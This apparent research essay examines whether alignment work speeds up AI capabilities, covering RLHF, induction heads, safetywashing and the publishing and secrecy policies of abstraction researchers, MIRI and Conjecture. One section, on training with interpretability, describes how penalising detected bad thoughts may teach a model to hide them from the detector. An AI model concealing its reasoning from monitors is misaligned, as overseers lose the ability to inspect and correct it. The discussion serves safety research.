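There were other routes to the short convolution. Mamba also credits RWKV-4, a separate project that used a similar trick. Allen-Zhu found that even averaging neighbouring word-pieces with random weights worked well. Mamba-3 has now dropped the separate short convolution, because a method inspired by control theory has a similar effect and adding the convolution back made the model slightly worse. With this many routes to the idea, researchers would soon have found it without Anthropic's work. That work may have brought H3 and Mamba forward by some months, though nobody has measured this.

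### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts their choices. The usual formula is

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 points higher than B, the network predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores.

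Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, saw it as a first step towards supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. He first wrote about the idea in 2015. A prototype with language models in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up, and a team under Geoffrey Irving finished the first full version in 2019. Christiano's team then improved the method until it seemed ready for products, and some of its members began applying it to OpenAI's commercial models before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

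Christiano defended the research two months later in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have tried the basic solution and seen how it fails. He also thought RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and he thought companies would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He expected safety researchers to cause only a small part of capabilities progress, because there are few of them and they aren't aiming for it.

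Christiano's last argument was that avoiding RLHF would not have gained much useful time. People would have kept underestimating AI systems for longer, and progress would then have been more sudden when they found out what the systems could do. He also expects most of the valuable safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to dangerous. One commenter replied that it would be better still if people found out later and then decided not to rush.

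Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which had been available since 2020. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. He also doubted that other companies would soon have developed RLHF, since the only other company with a working system was Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a free and convenient chatbot built on a model whose abilities the public hadn't yet noticed. He thought training on good examples of conversation would have had a very similar effect to RLHF.

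Habryka and Christiano ended up closer to agreement than they began. Habryka put total investment in AI at between $200 billion and $500 billion a year, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano accepted this as plausible. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money would go more directly into AGI and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft.

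These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought the share was much smaller. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

The evidence available in early 2023 couldn't settle how much RLHF had contributed. OpenAI had trained one model to imitate highly rated answers and a later one with reinforcement learning. Christiano called the difference between them modest, but OpenAI might also have changed the training data. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved badly that February, Habryka took it as a sign of what happens without RLHF, while others suspected that Microsoft had trained it poorly. Much of this evidence is consistent with one commenter's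 guess that RLHF might do little to improve a model's good answers but a lot to prevent bad ones, which a company must do before it can release a chatbot to the public.

Another objection was that Christiano's argument defeated itself, because his work made no difference if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered in the same discussion that doing something sooner and in a different way matters, and that this is the main effect anyone has in most of science. Research therefore usually makes results arrive sooner than they otherwise would, so one has to ask whether getting the safety benefit sooner is worth getting the capability gain sooner too.

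The safety benefit of RLHF came later than Christiano had planned. He wanted to move on quickly to more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He had expected these to start working on fairly small models, but he underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100. Christiano considered this delay the best argument against the work's impact, since researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else.

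### Using interpretability in training

In the newest cases, researchers train a model directly on what they find inside it. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes, which are small programs that read a particular property from a network's internal activity. The researchers used a probe to estimate how certain a language model was about its own factual claims, then used that estimate as a reward in reinforcement learning to make the model invent fewer facts. Earlier work mostly used probes to monitor or steer finished models.

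A model that invents fewer facts is both safer and easier to sell. The technique is also a small-scale version of finding a concept inside a network and training the network with it, which a theory of abstraction might allow. The probe didn't require such a theory because it only had to find a signal good enough for the task.

Goodfire, a company that develops and sells interpretability methods, wants to do this much more widely. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) compares training to an extremely expensive lottery ticket, because developers know so little about what a model will learn. The company hopes to control what models learn and to guide AI systems towards sharing human values. Investors recently put $150 million into Goodfire at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, though the company also has other projects,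 including research on Alzheimer's disease.

The plan started an argument among alignment researchers. The worry in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026), a forum discussion, is that using interpretability tools in training could ruin the tools. If developers penalise a model whenever a detector finds a bad thought, the model may learn to have the same thought in a form the detector misses. Some researchers call this kind of training "the most forbidden technique". Less of the argument was about whether the plan would speed up AI.

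One participant thought Goodfire's method might be different, because it breaks each training update into meaningful parts and chooses which to apply, but didn't know whether that was enough. Another cautiously argued that some AI designs could safely connect interpretability to the reward, and suggested that human compassion might work in a similar way.

The same problem could affect any test of an AI's concepts that came out of a theory of abstraction. Once a company had trained its models to pass the test, passing would be weaker evidence about their concepts. Spillover would then do harm both by making models more capable and by making a safety check less reliable.

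### Safety benchmarks and general ability

Case studies can only cover research that someone has traced. Ren and colleagues took a broader approach in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave dozens of language models ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined each model's results into one capability score. They then checked whether models with higher scores also did better on benchmarks that researchers use to measure safety.

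The correlation was high for many of the safety benchmarks. Scores also rose with the amount of computation used in training. A company could therefore train a bigger model and advertise its higher safety scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They recommend that safety researchers focus on goals they can measure separately from general ability.

This is good evidence that some safety benchmarks measure the wrong thing, but weak evidence on whether safety research causes capability gains. A larger model knows more facts, so it would score higher both on a benchmark that asks whether common myths are true and on a general knowledge exam. The two scores would rise together even if no safety researcher had contributed to either. Measuring spillover would require training two otherwise identical models, one with a safety technique and one without, and comparing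 their abilities.

A low correlation wouldn't rule out spillover either. A score for how well people understand a network's induction heads might not correlate with how capable the network is, but engineers could still use that understanding to design a better network, as Fu and colleagues did.

### What made the research easy to use

Olsson and colleagues made broad claims about in-context learning, but Fu and colleagues needed only a small part of them: a specific operation and two toy tasks that test for it. They could run the tasks on two-layer models with sequences of at most 30 symbols, so testing a new design took very little computation. The tasks were also informative, because transformers passed, models that needed less computation failed, and fixing the failure improved performance on real text. Companies already wanted a cheaper way to handle long texts.

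RLHF had similar advantages. It was a complete procedure that engineers could copy and test by asking people which answers they preferred. RLHF took about five years to reach a hugely popular product, compared with less than a year from Olsson and colleagues' paper to H3. Much of that time was spent waiting for language models good enough to make RLHF worthwhile.

A theory of abstraction so far offers little that would advance capabilities. Natural latents don't give engineers an operation to build into a network. Ordinary networks can probably already handle simple examples such as the bent coin and the hidden switch, so these don't reveal a weakness to fix. Companies would welcome models that learn from less data, but they have many other ways to pursue that.

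This could change well before anyone finishes the theory. For example, a researcher might use part of it to design a toy task that people find easy and current networks fail, to show that the networks lack some natural abstraction. That would be a sensible alignment experiment, but it would also help engineers in much the same way the marker task helped the designers of H3.

Participants in the 2023 forum discussion disagreed about whether such a result benefits capabilities researchers or alignment researchers more. One argued that it benefits capabilities researchers more, because there are more of them and their problems are easier. This commenter was particularly worried about methods for locating the optimisation algorithms inside a network, which Wentworth's plan to retarget an AI's search would also need. Another replied that if a goal is easy because there are many ways to reach it,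 one more way adds little, whereas a single workable approach to a very hard problem could be hugely valuable.

The history of the short convolution fits the reply, since engineers could have found it in several other ways. A theory of abstraction may be harder to replace. Automated search found the short convolution because it is a small change that improves a test score within hours. A general method for locating concepts inside networks may be much harder to find through automated search, so alignment researchers could have more influence on when it arrives. Companies would also have an immediate use for it, because developers already know how to turn a signal from inside a model into a training reward.

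## What have abstraction researchers published, and what have they withheld?

Abstraction researchers publish a lot of mathematics but are more guarded about how to build capable AI. John Wentworth has refused to list the obstacles he sees between neural networks and human-level AI. Thane Ruthenis keeps detailed ideas for compression algorithms private. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, won't speculate about what would make AI more powerful. Outsiders can't tell how much these researchers withhold.

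### Wentworth's case for publishing

Wentworth wrote a forum post in 2022 about how alignment researchers should decide what to keep private. He thinks the useful parts of alignment research are largely about understanding intelligence, and that this understanding naturally produces insights relevant to capabilities. He still advised most theorists to publish freely, because hardly anyone will read their work.

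Wentworth calls this the "nobody cares" model. The typical paper gets roughly no citations except from its own authors. Even a good theoretical idea usually takes months to apply, and often needs a further insight or a component that nobody has built yet. Machine-learning engineers know this, so they ignore most ideas until somebody shows one working. Wentworth thought this was the main reason alignment theory seldom advances capabilities.

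The advice applies only to theorists with little reputation outside alignment, and only if they avoid impressive demonstrations. It also excludes work that would immediately improve AI systems. Wentworth would not publish such work, and might not tell anyone about it, because even if only a few people read it, one of them could build a demonstration. He wouldn't worry about a government reading his private documents, since a spy agency has no reason to publish what it steals. Only work that could let such an agency build dangerous AI itself, with little further effort, would need serious security.

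He expected most secrecy to be temporary. A researcher would keep an idea private long enough to try it on a small problem and see whether it had any immediate use.

Wentworth said that he didn't much trust his own judgement on security, and asked for criticism. Steven Byrnes replied that the people to worry about were a few pioneers working on the next big idea in AI long before it arrives, not the many engineers who follow whatever is useful now. When the fastest vehicle is a train, newspapers report on better trains, but someone trying to build the first rocket will be searching the obscure literature on heat-resistant tiles.

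Wentworth first defended himself by arguing that a pioneer would have to find his work, would probably come across a lot of writing about alignment on the way, and would have to see the theory's value without a demonstration. He then decided that these obstacles weren't enough. There was so little technical work on abstraction that anyone looking for it could easily find his, and he expected a pioneer to be looking for it. A few days' attention would be enough to recognise its value. Byrnes added that readers can take the technical insights and ignore the warnings, much as Byrnes learns from Yann LeCun's ideas while dismissing LeCun's views on alignment.

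The leading theorist of abstraction has said publicly that he isn't confident nobody will use his work to build an unaligned AGI. He didn't say that this was likely, or that the theory would be enough by itself. He also thought that someone who already knew what to look for would work out the key ideas with or without him, so he wanted to recruit such people. He imagined the typical one as a younger version of himself.

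### The overlap between alignment and capabilities

Another commenter pointed out that a researcher who judges each result separately will publish nearly all of them. If the work turns out to matter, the last 5% will look dangerous when the other 95% is already public, and someone else may supply the rest.

Wentworth guessed that publishing 95% of the ideas needed for some result would shorten the time until strangers achieved it by about 10%, and that publishing all of them without an impressive demonstration might shorten it by 20%. He compared the ideas to a software library. Programmers who need what the library does will often start from scratch if it is only 95% finished, and few will find it even when it is complete.

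He had no data behind these figures, and two years is a long time in AI. He also accepted the core of the objection, which is that if his work is useful for alignment, it is probably relevant to capabilities too. He is therefore most likely to regret publishing if the research succeeds.

In the same reply, he said that aligning an AI requires a detailed understanding of nearly all the core parts of intelligence, so any team with that understanding could build AGI very easily. On this view, a finished theory would advance capabilities as well as alignment.

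### What Wentworth did next

At the end of 2022, in answer to readers' questions about his annual update, Wentworth said he might write a paper about natural abstractions in the hope of tempting some complex-systems theorists to develop the theory further. He gave this as an example of a plan that relies on other people only to do what they would do anyway.

Another reader asked how soon he expected AGI. He thought deep learning was about one transformer-sized advance away, and that this advance would be considerably harder than the last. He wouldn't say why, writing that spelling out the technical hurdles was "exactly the sort of thing which potentially accelerates the shift".

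Wentworth has not stated a general rule that covers both answers, but one is easy to infer. He will explain how the world can be summarised and how minds might represent it, but he won't say what neural networks lack. A company could immediately assign a team to each item on a list of missing pieces, whereas it would have to do a lot of work to get anything from a theorem about natural latents. This fits his earlier distinction between immediately useful work and other work.

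The rule is harder to apply as the theory advances. John Wentworth's 2025 update lists the theory's missing pieces. If one of these is also a hurdle for neural networks, he has published part of the list of hurdles he refused to give in 2022. Only he knows whether the lists overlap, but they might, since he claims that alignment needs nearly all the core parts of intelligence.

The rule also depends on guessing correctly what will matter. In the 2022 answer about AGI, Wentworth openly mentioned connecting many GPT-style systems so that they achieve more by talking to each other, a route he thought unlikely to work soon. Developers now use large teams of AI agents on hard problems. His remark can't have made much difference, because the idea was obvious, but a less obvious idea might have seemed just as safe to mention.

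### Obscurity and influence

A reader also asked whether Wentworth still planned to train an aligned AGI without the big AI companies. He replied that he didn't expect any of them to become unusually well run and join a cooperative effort. He expected them to follow whatever ideas were popular. If alignment researchers converged on decoding the internal language of neural networks, he thought the companies would probably join in and do a lot of useful work. He said he could encourage this by training people and publicising that different lines of research were converging.

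That plan requires people to notice the research, so it conflicts with the "nobody cares" model, which relies on obscurity. Wentworth had recognised the difficulty in the 2022 post, where he wrote that anyone who relies on obscurity has to commit to staying obscure, at least until they are confident that their earlier work won't speed up capabilities dangerously.

Another theorist in that discussion thought the model was self-defeating. If nobody cared about the work, whoever builds AGI wouldn't know about it and so couldn't use it for alignment. The theorist also wanted others to build on the work, which meant attracting talented computer scientists, many of whom want recognition. Wentworth replied that people who know which questions to ask can find research that isn't famous. This is a reasonable answer about alignment researchers, but Byrnes made the same point about pioneers.

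The theorist accepted that publishing might bring AGI sooner. They thought humanity's chances were better if the advance came from theoretical insight rather than trial and error, especially when the same insights help with alignment. They tried to discourage people from using the work for capabilities and accepted that some might anyway, though they weren't confident that this was right.

Wentworth's reasons for seeking a wide audience have since weakened. In 2022 he gave a 40% chance that the field would converge on decoding networks' internal language within one to two years. By the end of 2024 he had largely given up hope that alignment would soon become a mature field with agreed problems and methods. He and David Lorell expected to do more of the work themselves, with help from fewer people on narrower projects. If only a few people are likely to help, he would lose much less by sharing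 results with them privately than he would have expected in 2022.

He has continued to publish anyway, perhaps for other reasons, such as getting criticism or finding another collaborator. He estimated in 2024 that working with Lorell had roughly tripled his productivity, so finding even one more person like Lorell could justify publishing a lot.

The 2024 update also mentioned several results that the pair had not yet written up, including improvements to the theory of natural latents. Wentworth gave no sign that they were withholding these for safety. Researchers often leave results unpublished because writing them up takes time, so an unpublished result is poor evidence of secrecy.

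### Products as demonstrations

Wentworth's attempts to build products are harder to reconcile with his policy. When he applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for money to study natural abstractions, he suggested he might also release products to test his hypotheses, according to the fund's evaluator in *Trying to understand John Wentworth’s research agenda*. The evaluator turned the assessment into a public dialogue so that more people could learn about the research.

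Wentworth's planned image editor would have been the kind of impressive demonstration he had told theorists to avoid, and the fluid simulator might have attracted even more attention. Engineers who had ignored the theory would then have had a good reason to read everything he had already published about it.

Neither project succeeded, so he never had to choose between obscurity and the feedback he wanted from users. He could have released a product without explaining how it worked, or tested it with a small group. But his earlier mathematics would still have been public, and people would have learned from a successful product that the mathematics was worth studying.

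### Ruthenis's rule

Ruthenis published *Research Agenda* in September 2025, along with four follow-up posts on consecutive days. The posts discuss the theory openly, but Ruthenis thinks people shouldn't publish specific designs for powerful compression algorithms, which would also be powerful predictors.

In the agenda, Ruthenis offers readers $5 to $100, from a pool of $500, for pointing out a serious flaw or sending useful papers and ideas. In a footnote, Ruthenis asks them to send an idea by private message if it seems "exfohazardous", meaning that it is safe for its holder to know but harmful if it spreads.

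The commenter who worried about reinforcement learning asked what precautions Ruthenis would take. Ruthenis proposed sharing dual-use work only with specific people known to understand the risk from AGI properly, be able to avoid talking about the work in public, and have something useful to contribute. Ruthenis added that groups of people manage to keep commercial secrets, and that keeping dual-use work secret was similar except for the higher stakes.

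The commenter wasn't reassured. They wrote that AI researchers are notoriously bad at this, and that the people running OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have said similar things when their organisations were starting. The commenter stressed that they weren't questioning Ruthenis's ability or motives. Ruthenis replied, "I'm painfully aware of all the skulls lying around", but didn't explain how this project would avoid the same outcome.

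The comparison with AI companies shows a limit of secrecy, since a company can protect its methods perfectly and still use them to build a dangerous system. Ruthenis's conditions concern whether people understand the risk and can keep quiet when they join, but don't cover what happens if those people later disagree about what to build, or decide they have to build it before somebody less careful does.

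In his 2022 post, Wentworth warned against assuming that it is fine to share ideas with everyone in the alignment community. He argued that alignment researchers are no better than anyone else at telling a safe program from a dangerous one, and that most of them, himself included, are not careful about what code they run. Somebody could meet all of Ruthenis's conditions and still start a dangerous program by mistake. But Wentworth did think insiders would be less likely to publish a private idea, because doing so would ruin their reputations.

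Secrecy also makes it harder for others to judge the project's merit. The commenter who had published on program induction pressed Ruthenis to explain what was new about the approach. Ruthenis started to answer, then decided that explaining one's advantage in public might be unwise and promised a private message instead. Ruthenis asked the commenter to post their impressions afterwards, so that other readers would know whether the reasons were convincing. This is a sensible compromise, though readers have to trust the judgement of one person who has seen the argument.

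The line between theory and algorithms may also be getting less useful. Ruthenis thought the agenda was not far from being fully formalised, and that mathematical AI systems could then do years of research in almost no time. Ruthenis wasn't relying on this but considered it a real possibility. AI systems have since become much better at research mathematics, so publishing a precise statement of the problem may give away much more of the solution than it would have a few years ago.

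In a separate forum discussion about whether alignment research should be partly private, one participant suggested calling exfohazards "trade secrets", because everybody understands why an engineering project keeps its methods private. Some people, by contrast, think that those who worry about discovering something dangerous are exaggerating their own importance. The other participant had mostly given up on persuading such people. The first participant thought the new name would still be useful with governments, contractors and ordinary software engineers, whom a large project might eventually need.

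### Byrnes's reluctant acceptance

Byrnes would accept a paranoid and very pessimistic researcher reverse-engineering the neocortex only under strict conditions. The researcher would have to keep the results extremely secret unless they had a great theory of how sharing them would help make AGI safe and beneficial, and they would need good judgement about this. In that case, Byrnes wrote, "I guess I'd be grudgingly OK with that".

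Ruthenis thanked Byrnes for the vote of confidence. Byrnes replied that the sentence was a conditional and left open whether Ruthenis met the condition. Byrnes hoped that both of them had good judgement but thought it was hard to know. The weak point in any arrangement like this is that people with poor judgement usually think their judgement is good.

Byrnes opposes reverse-engineering the neocortex. In Byrnes's view, the neocortex is mostly a general-purpose learning system, and older regions, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, supply the basic drives, including the social instincts that lead people to care about each other. Somebody who worked out the neocortex before the social instincts would know how to build a powerful learner but not how to give it good motives, so Byrnes would rather researchers work on those instincts.

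A theory of abstraction is on the dangerous side of this division. It would describe how a learner builds a model of the world, which is roughly what the neocortex does, but not what the learner should want. Wentworth would presumably reply that people can't give an AI a good goal until they can find the concept of that goal inside it.

Byrnes also has a stricter test than Wentworth for what to publish. Under this test, a researcher would ideally work out the whole path to AGI privately, without even writing it down, and then publish nothing that lies on it. How soon anyone could use a result wouldn't matter, because the pioneers who need it will find it. Byrnes admits that the first step is hard.

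The two tests can lead to opposite decisions about the same result. Suppose someone proved which summaries a network can learn from a realistic amount of data, but had no method for training one. Under Wentworth's test, they could probably publish the proof, since nobody could use it immediately. Under Byrnes's test, they should keep it private if the builders of AGI would eventually need it. The tests could conflict over much of the theory of abstraction, because it is far from practical use but concerns something those builders might well be missing.

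### Kosoy and other theorists

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is a separate project from Wentworth's. She wants a mathematical definition of an agent that learns about the world and makes long-term plans, so that people can prove when one is safe. She also wants to know why the world is learnable at all. She suspects that deep learning works partly because real things are made of parts, and because what happens at one scale of space or time can often be separated from what happens at another. This idea is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis.

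Kosoy explains all this openly, but she has declined to speculate about what would make AI more powerful. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Petillo suggested that developers would eventually add something like reinforcement learning to language models to make them more creative. Kosoy began to say that it would be either reinforcement learning or something else, then stopped, saying that "it's not good information to have out there".

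Later in the interview, though, Kosoy said she hopes to find what she calls the frugal universal prior. A prior is a learner's starting assumption about which explanations are likely. This one would be broad enough to cover a huge variety of real situations, but organised so that a clever algorithm could learn efficiently using it, perhaps by exploiting the way things are made of parts. Finding both the prior and the algorithm would be an important advance in capabilities.

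Like Ruthenis, she is willing to describe a goal that would be dual-use if anyone reached it. She seems more reluctant when a description might tell developers what to try next. She also told Petillo that the theory might lead to completely new types of AI algorithm that people would understand much better than deep learning. That would be a safety benefit, but a company might adopt such an algorithm simply because it performed better.

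Kosoy had reasons to favour openness. She thought AI that threatened humanity's existence was probably several decades away, which would leave more time for the theory to help. She also thought the main bottleneck was a shortage of theorists, and it is hard to recruit people to a project they can't read about.

It is less clear what other theorists would withhold. Sam Eisenstat and Abram Demski have published their work on condensation, including its open problems and possible uses in neural networks. That doesn't show whether they considered the effect on capabilities or kept anything back.

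Researchers in singular learning theory study how the shape of a network's possible solutions affects what it learns. Kosoy thinks they work much more closely with experimenters than she does, and she considers this good. Working closely with experimenters also gives them less of the protection that Wentworth described, because engineers can see sooner whether an idea works. Computational mechanics, which studies the smallest models that predict a process as well as possible, raises the same issue when researchers use it to look for those models inside trained networks. Both groups' policies on withholding results are also unclear, although both may have to decide what to withhold earlier than Wentworth does.

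## When does withholding results work?

Withholding a result works if it delays dangerous AI by more than it delays alignment, and if everyone who knows the result keeps it private. The best candidates are results that are close to improving real systems and that few people know. Keeping early theory secret is harder to justify, because companies have little use for it and the researchers need outsiders to find their mistakes.

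### The case for secrecy

Nate Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, supports interpretability research but doesn't think all of it should stay public forever. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies alignment. He expects that researchers in any field who come to understand AI well enough to improve humanity's chances will find serious capability gains along the way, so they will have to start working privately before they reach those gains. In 2023 he guessed that interpretability was not yet close to needing privacy, and that secrecy would hold back the field's growth.

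Soares would like researchers from several organisations to form a network whose members share results freely with each other and promise not to use them to build more powerful AI. He also thought it much more urgent to stop companies publishing direct capabilities research.

A commenter on his post argued that the overlap is almost unavoidable. Someone studying how an AI could keep its goals while improving itself might run small self-improvement experiments in a closed environment. People who didn't care whether the AI kept its goals could also use any method that worked.

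Tamsin Leake, who founded the alignment organisation Orthogonal, goes further and thinks nearly every idea about AI could be an exfohazard, a word that *Can Knowledge Hurt You?* traces to Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Many more people are trying to build superintelligence than to align it, and they have more money. Leake also suspects that alignment researchers reason better on average. If so, they are more likely to have worked out an idea already, and publishing it mainly informs everyone else. Leake doesn't accept that an idea is safe to repeat because it is already public, since an idea that has spread 85% of the way can still do harm by reaching 87%.

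Leake's test is whether publishing a result would help alignment more than it helps capabilities. If publication would bring a workable alignment method six months closer and dangerous AI two months closer, alignment gains four months on dangerous AI. Most people on both sides accept something like this test but disagree about how much a result would help each field.

Leake would still publish work on decision theory and on what goals an AI should have, but is much more worried about methods for making an AI pursue a goal. By that standard, a theory for locating an AI's concepts so that people can set one as its goal would be kept private. Leake admitted that there was nowhere suitable to share such work privately, and said that people who found it hard to keep their ideas to themselves would do better to stop thinking about AI.

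### The case for openness

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan present the opposing view in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). One of them recalled in a comment under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* that the discussion began after people on Twitter became alarmed by H3, the language model design that drew on induction heads.

The basic argument for publishing is that alignment is probably too hard for small groups working separately. Newcomers can't build on documents they aren't allowed to see. Publications also attract outsiders to the field and help unknown researchers get jobs. People who expect critical readers check their findings more carefully and explain them better.

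But Hobbhahn and Chan don't recommend publishing everything. They think interpretability has caused few capability gains so far, but perhaps only because the tools aren't good enough to be useful yet. They also point out that a few findings have most of the impact, so someone who has published five minor results without doing harm has learned little about whether publishing a major one is safe.

"Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?" recommends "differential publishing", or sharing risky work with a few trusted people first and publishing harmless work widely. A researcher can share a private document, post on an alignment forum, put a paper online or submit it to a conference, and each step reaches more people who care mainly about capabilities. The post treats basic insights into how networks work as riskier than methods for detecting something in a network, such as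 probes. Probes seem riskier now that researchers have used one as a training reward.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, cares more about which projects people choose than about what they publish. He thinks that if publishing a result would do harm, its discoverer should probably have worked on something else. This is good advice when a safer project would have similar benefits, but it is less helpful to Wentworth, who thinks most otherwise promising alignment plans will get stuck without a theory of abstraction.

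Another contributor thought alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one roughly as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training it. They expected that much understanding to carry a high risk of massive capability improvements. They wanted organisations to start using confidentiality agreements early, because setting up trusted channels later would take valuable time.

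A commenter who disagreed with Leake compared the sizes of the two fields. If there are ten capabilities researchers for every alignment researcher, and all are equally able, moving every alignment researcher to capabilities would speed up capabilities research by only about 10%. If secrecy halved the speed of alignment research, the proportional loss to alignment would be much larger. The argument assumes that alignment research is not unusually good at producing capability gains. Leake offered RLHF as a counterexample, and a working theory of what networks learn might be another.

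There is also a practical argument for sharing tools, which is that many users can improve them. A commenter under Soares's post compared interpretability to PyTorch, a machine-learning library that thousands of people have improved by using it, complaining about it and making small changes. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if, five years on, everyone could look inside their models fairly easily. The comparison fits software better than theorems, so it would apply to a theory of abstraction mainly after someone had turned the theory into a tool.

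### The unilateralist's curse

Secrecy can fail even when most people judge a result correctly, because one group that gets it wrong can publish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. If N groups hold a result that should stay private, and each has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one publishes is

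P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With five groups and a 20% chance of error each, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With ten groups it is 89%. This can happen even if every group wants the best for everybody and makes honest, unbiased estimates, because the group with the most optimistic estimate decides what happens.

The formula assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. If all five always reached the same conclusion, the risk would stay at 20%. Alignment researchers read many of the same arguments, so the true risk is probably between 20% and 67%.

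Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position become less willing to act alone. The groups could discuss the result and try to agree, though discussing it might spread it. They could also vote. If each of the five groups independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong only about 6% of the time.

A group that can't consult the others can still demand stronger evidence before it publishes. In one of the paper's models, the true value of publishing and the error in each group's estimate both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A group acting alone should publish whenever its estimate is above zero. With two groups, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, each should require one above 1.

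*Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* proposes a related norm for conversations: if a colleague tells you something they consider dangerous to spread, you should keep it private even if you disagree. Researchers often find each other's ideas about AI risk ridiculous, and nobody knows for certain whose are right, so a listener could be wrong to dismiss the danger.

### The errors of caution

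The same arithmetic applies when any one group can block a release. If all five groups must approve the release of a harmless, useful result, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, the result stays private 67% of the time. Requiring unanimity nearly eliminates wrong releases but makes wrong refusals common. A majority vote would be wrong about 6% of the time in either direction.

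*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds that people already face strong pressure to conform. It quotes Bostrom and colleagues admitting that their principle might not have had good effects historically, because a lot of progress came from people whose contemporaries opposed them. The post cites Ignaz Semmelweis, who tried to persuade his fellow doctors to wash their hands. A commenter replied that most past inventors only affected when an invention arrived, whereas a modern invention could decide whether humanity survives. That is a good reason for caution about a method that could train a much more powerful AI next month, but a weaker one for a theorem that still needs years of work.

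MIRI has had this kind of false alarm. Its researchers developed logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. According to Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, they "tried paranoidly" to make sure it wasn't dangerous before releasing it. In 2018, Soares wrote that machine-learning researchers weren't using it.

Worry about advancing capabilities also affects researchers before they have a result to withhold. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* called for caution, but its writer later withdrew much of their support for it. They had been too new to the field to judge which research was dangerous. They also thought their determination never to advance capabilities, even slightly or indirectly, had slowed their own progress. Nanda thinks such worry is common among newcomers, whose first projects are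 unlikely to produce good research, let alone accidentally advance capabilities.

### MIRI's nondisclosure policy

In 2018, MIRI decided to keep most of its results internal unless someone made an explicit case for releasing them, usually based on a particular safety benefit (Nate Soares, *2018 Update*, 2018). The policy covered, among other research, a search for new foundations for machine learning that would be easier to understand and align than today's methods.

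Soares used two comparisons from mathematics to explain why he couldn't tell whether the work would affect capabilities. One was interval arithmetic, in which a computer tracks a lower and an upper limit instead of a single number. For example, if a length is between 2 and 2.1 metres, its square root is between 1.41 and 1.45. This prevents unnoticed errors but doesn't make calculations faster, so publishing a safety idea like it wouldn't advance capabilities.

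The other comparison was probability theory, which can't recognise a photograph of a cat by itself but was central to developing the methods that can. If MIRI's ideas turned out to be like that, publishing them might help others find new ways to build powerful AI many years later.

In a theory of abstraction, a test of whether a supposed concept is a real unit would often resemble interval arithmetic, while an explanation of which concepts training finds, and how quickly, would be much more like probability theory. Researchers may not know which kind of result they have until long after they find it.

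The policy was also meant to help researchers think. Some at MIRI, including Soares, had noticed that they avoided lines of thought because they hadn't worked out whether the ideas would be safe to share. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everybody knew that nothing would be shared outside. MIRI therefore let people develop ideas first and decide later whether to publish them. This benefit doesn't depend on whether the fears about sharing are justified.

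Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. Donors would find it harder to judge the work, MIRI would have fewer ways to find and assess new researchers, and outsiders would give less feedback. He thought faster research would outweigh these drawbacks.

MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) described a great year in which research had continued at a good pace and recruitment was increasingly successful. But at the end of 2020 MIRI reported limited progress on these research directions, which had previously excited its leaders most, and said the leaders were looking for more promising ones.

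Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since the research was always speculative and most attempts to replace the foundations of machine learning would probably fail even if the work were published. But faster progress was supposed to justify the policy's drawbacks, and the policy didn't produce enough of it to matter. MIRI also seems to have had less to protect than it had feared. Other researchers can't learn much from the failure because MIRI didn't publish the technical details.

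### Conjecture's three levels

*Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sets out how employees of Conjecture, an alignment company led by Connor Leahy, may share information that could bring AGI closer. Employees label each project secret, private or public. They may share secret information only with named individuals and private information only with certain groups. Any new technical or conceptual project that could conceivably improve capabilities starts as secret. Wentworth, Byrnes and Kosoy were among the people who gave feedback on the policy.

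The policy explains the need for limits with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that everyone does is 74%. If each has a 95% chance, the figure is 21%, and at 90% it is 4%. Limiting a project to five people at 95% each raises the figure from 21% to 77%. Each secret project therefore has a list of the people who know about it, and they normally discuss it aloud instead of in writing. Anyone who deliberately leaks a secret, including a senior manager, loses their job.

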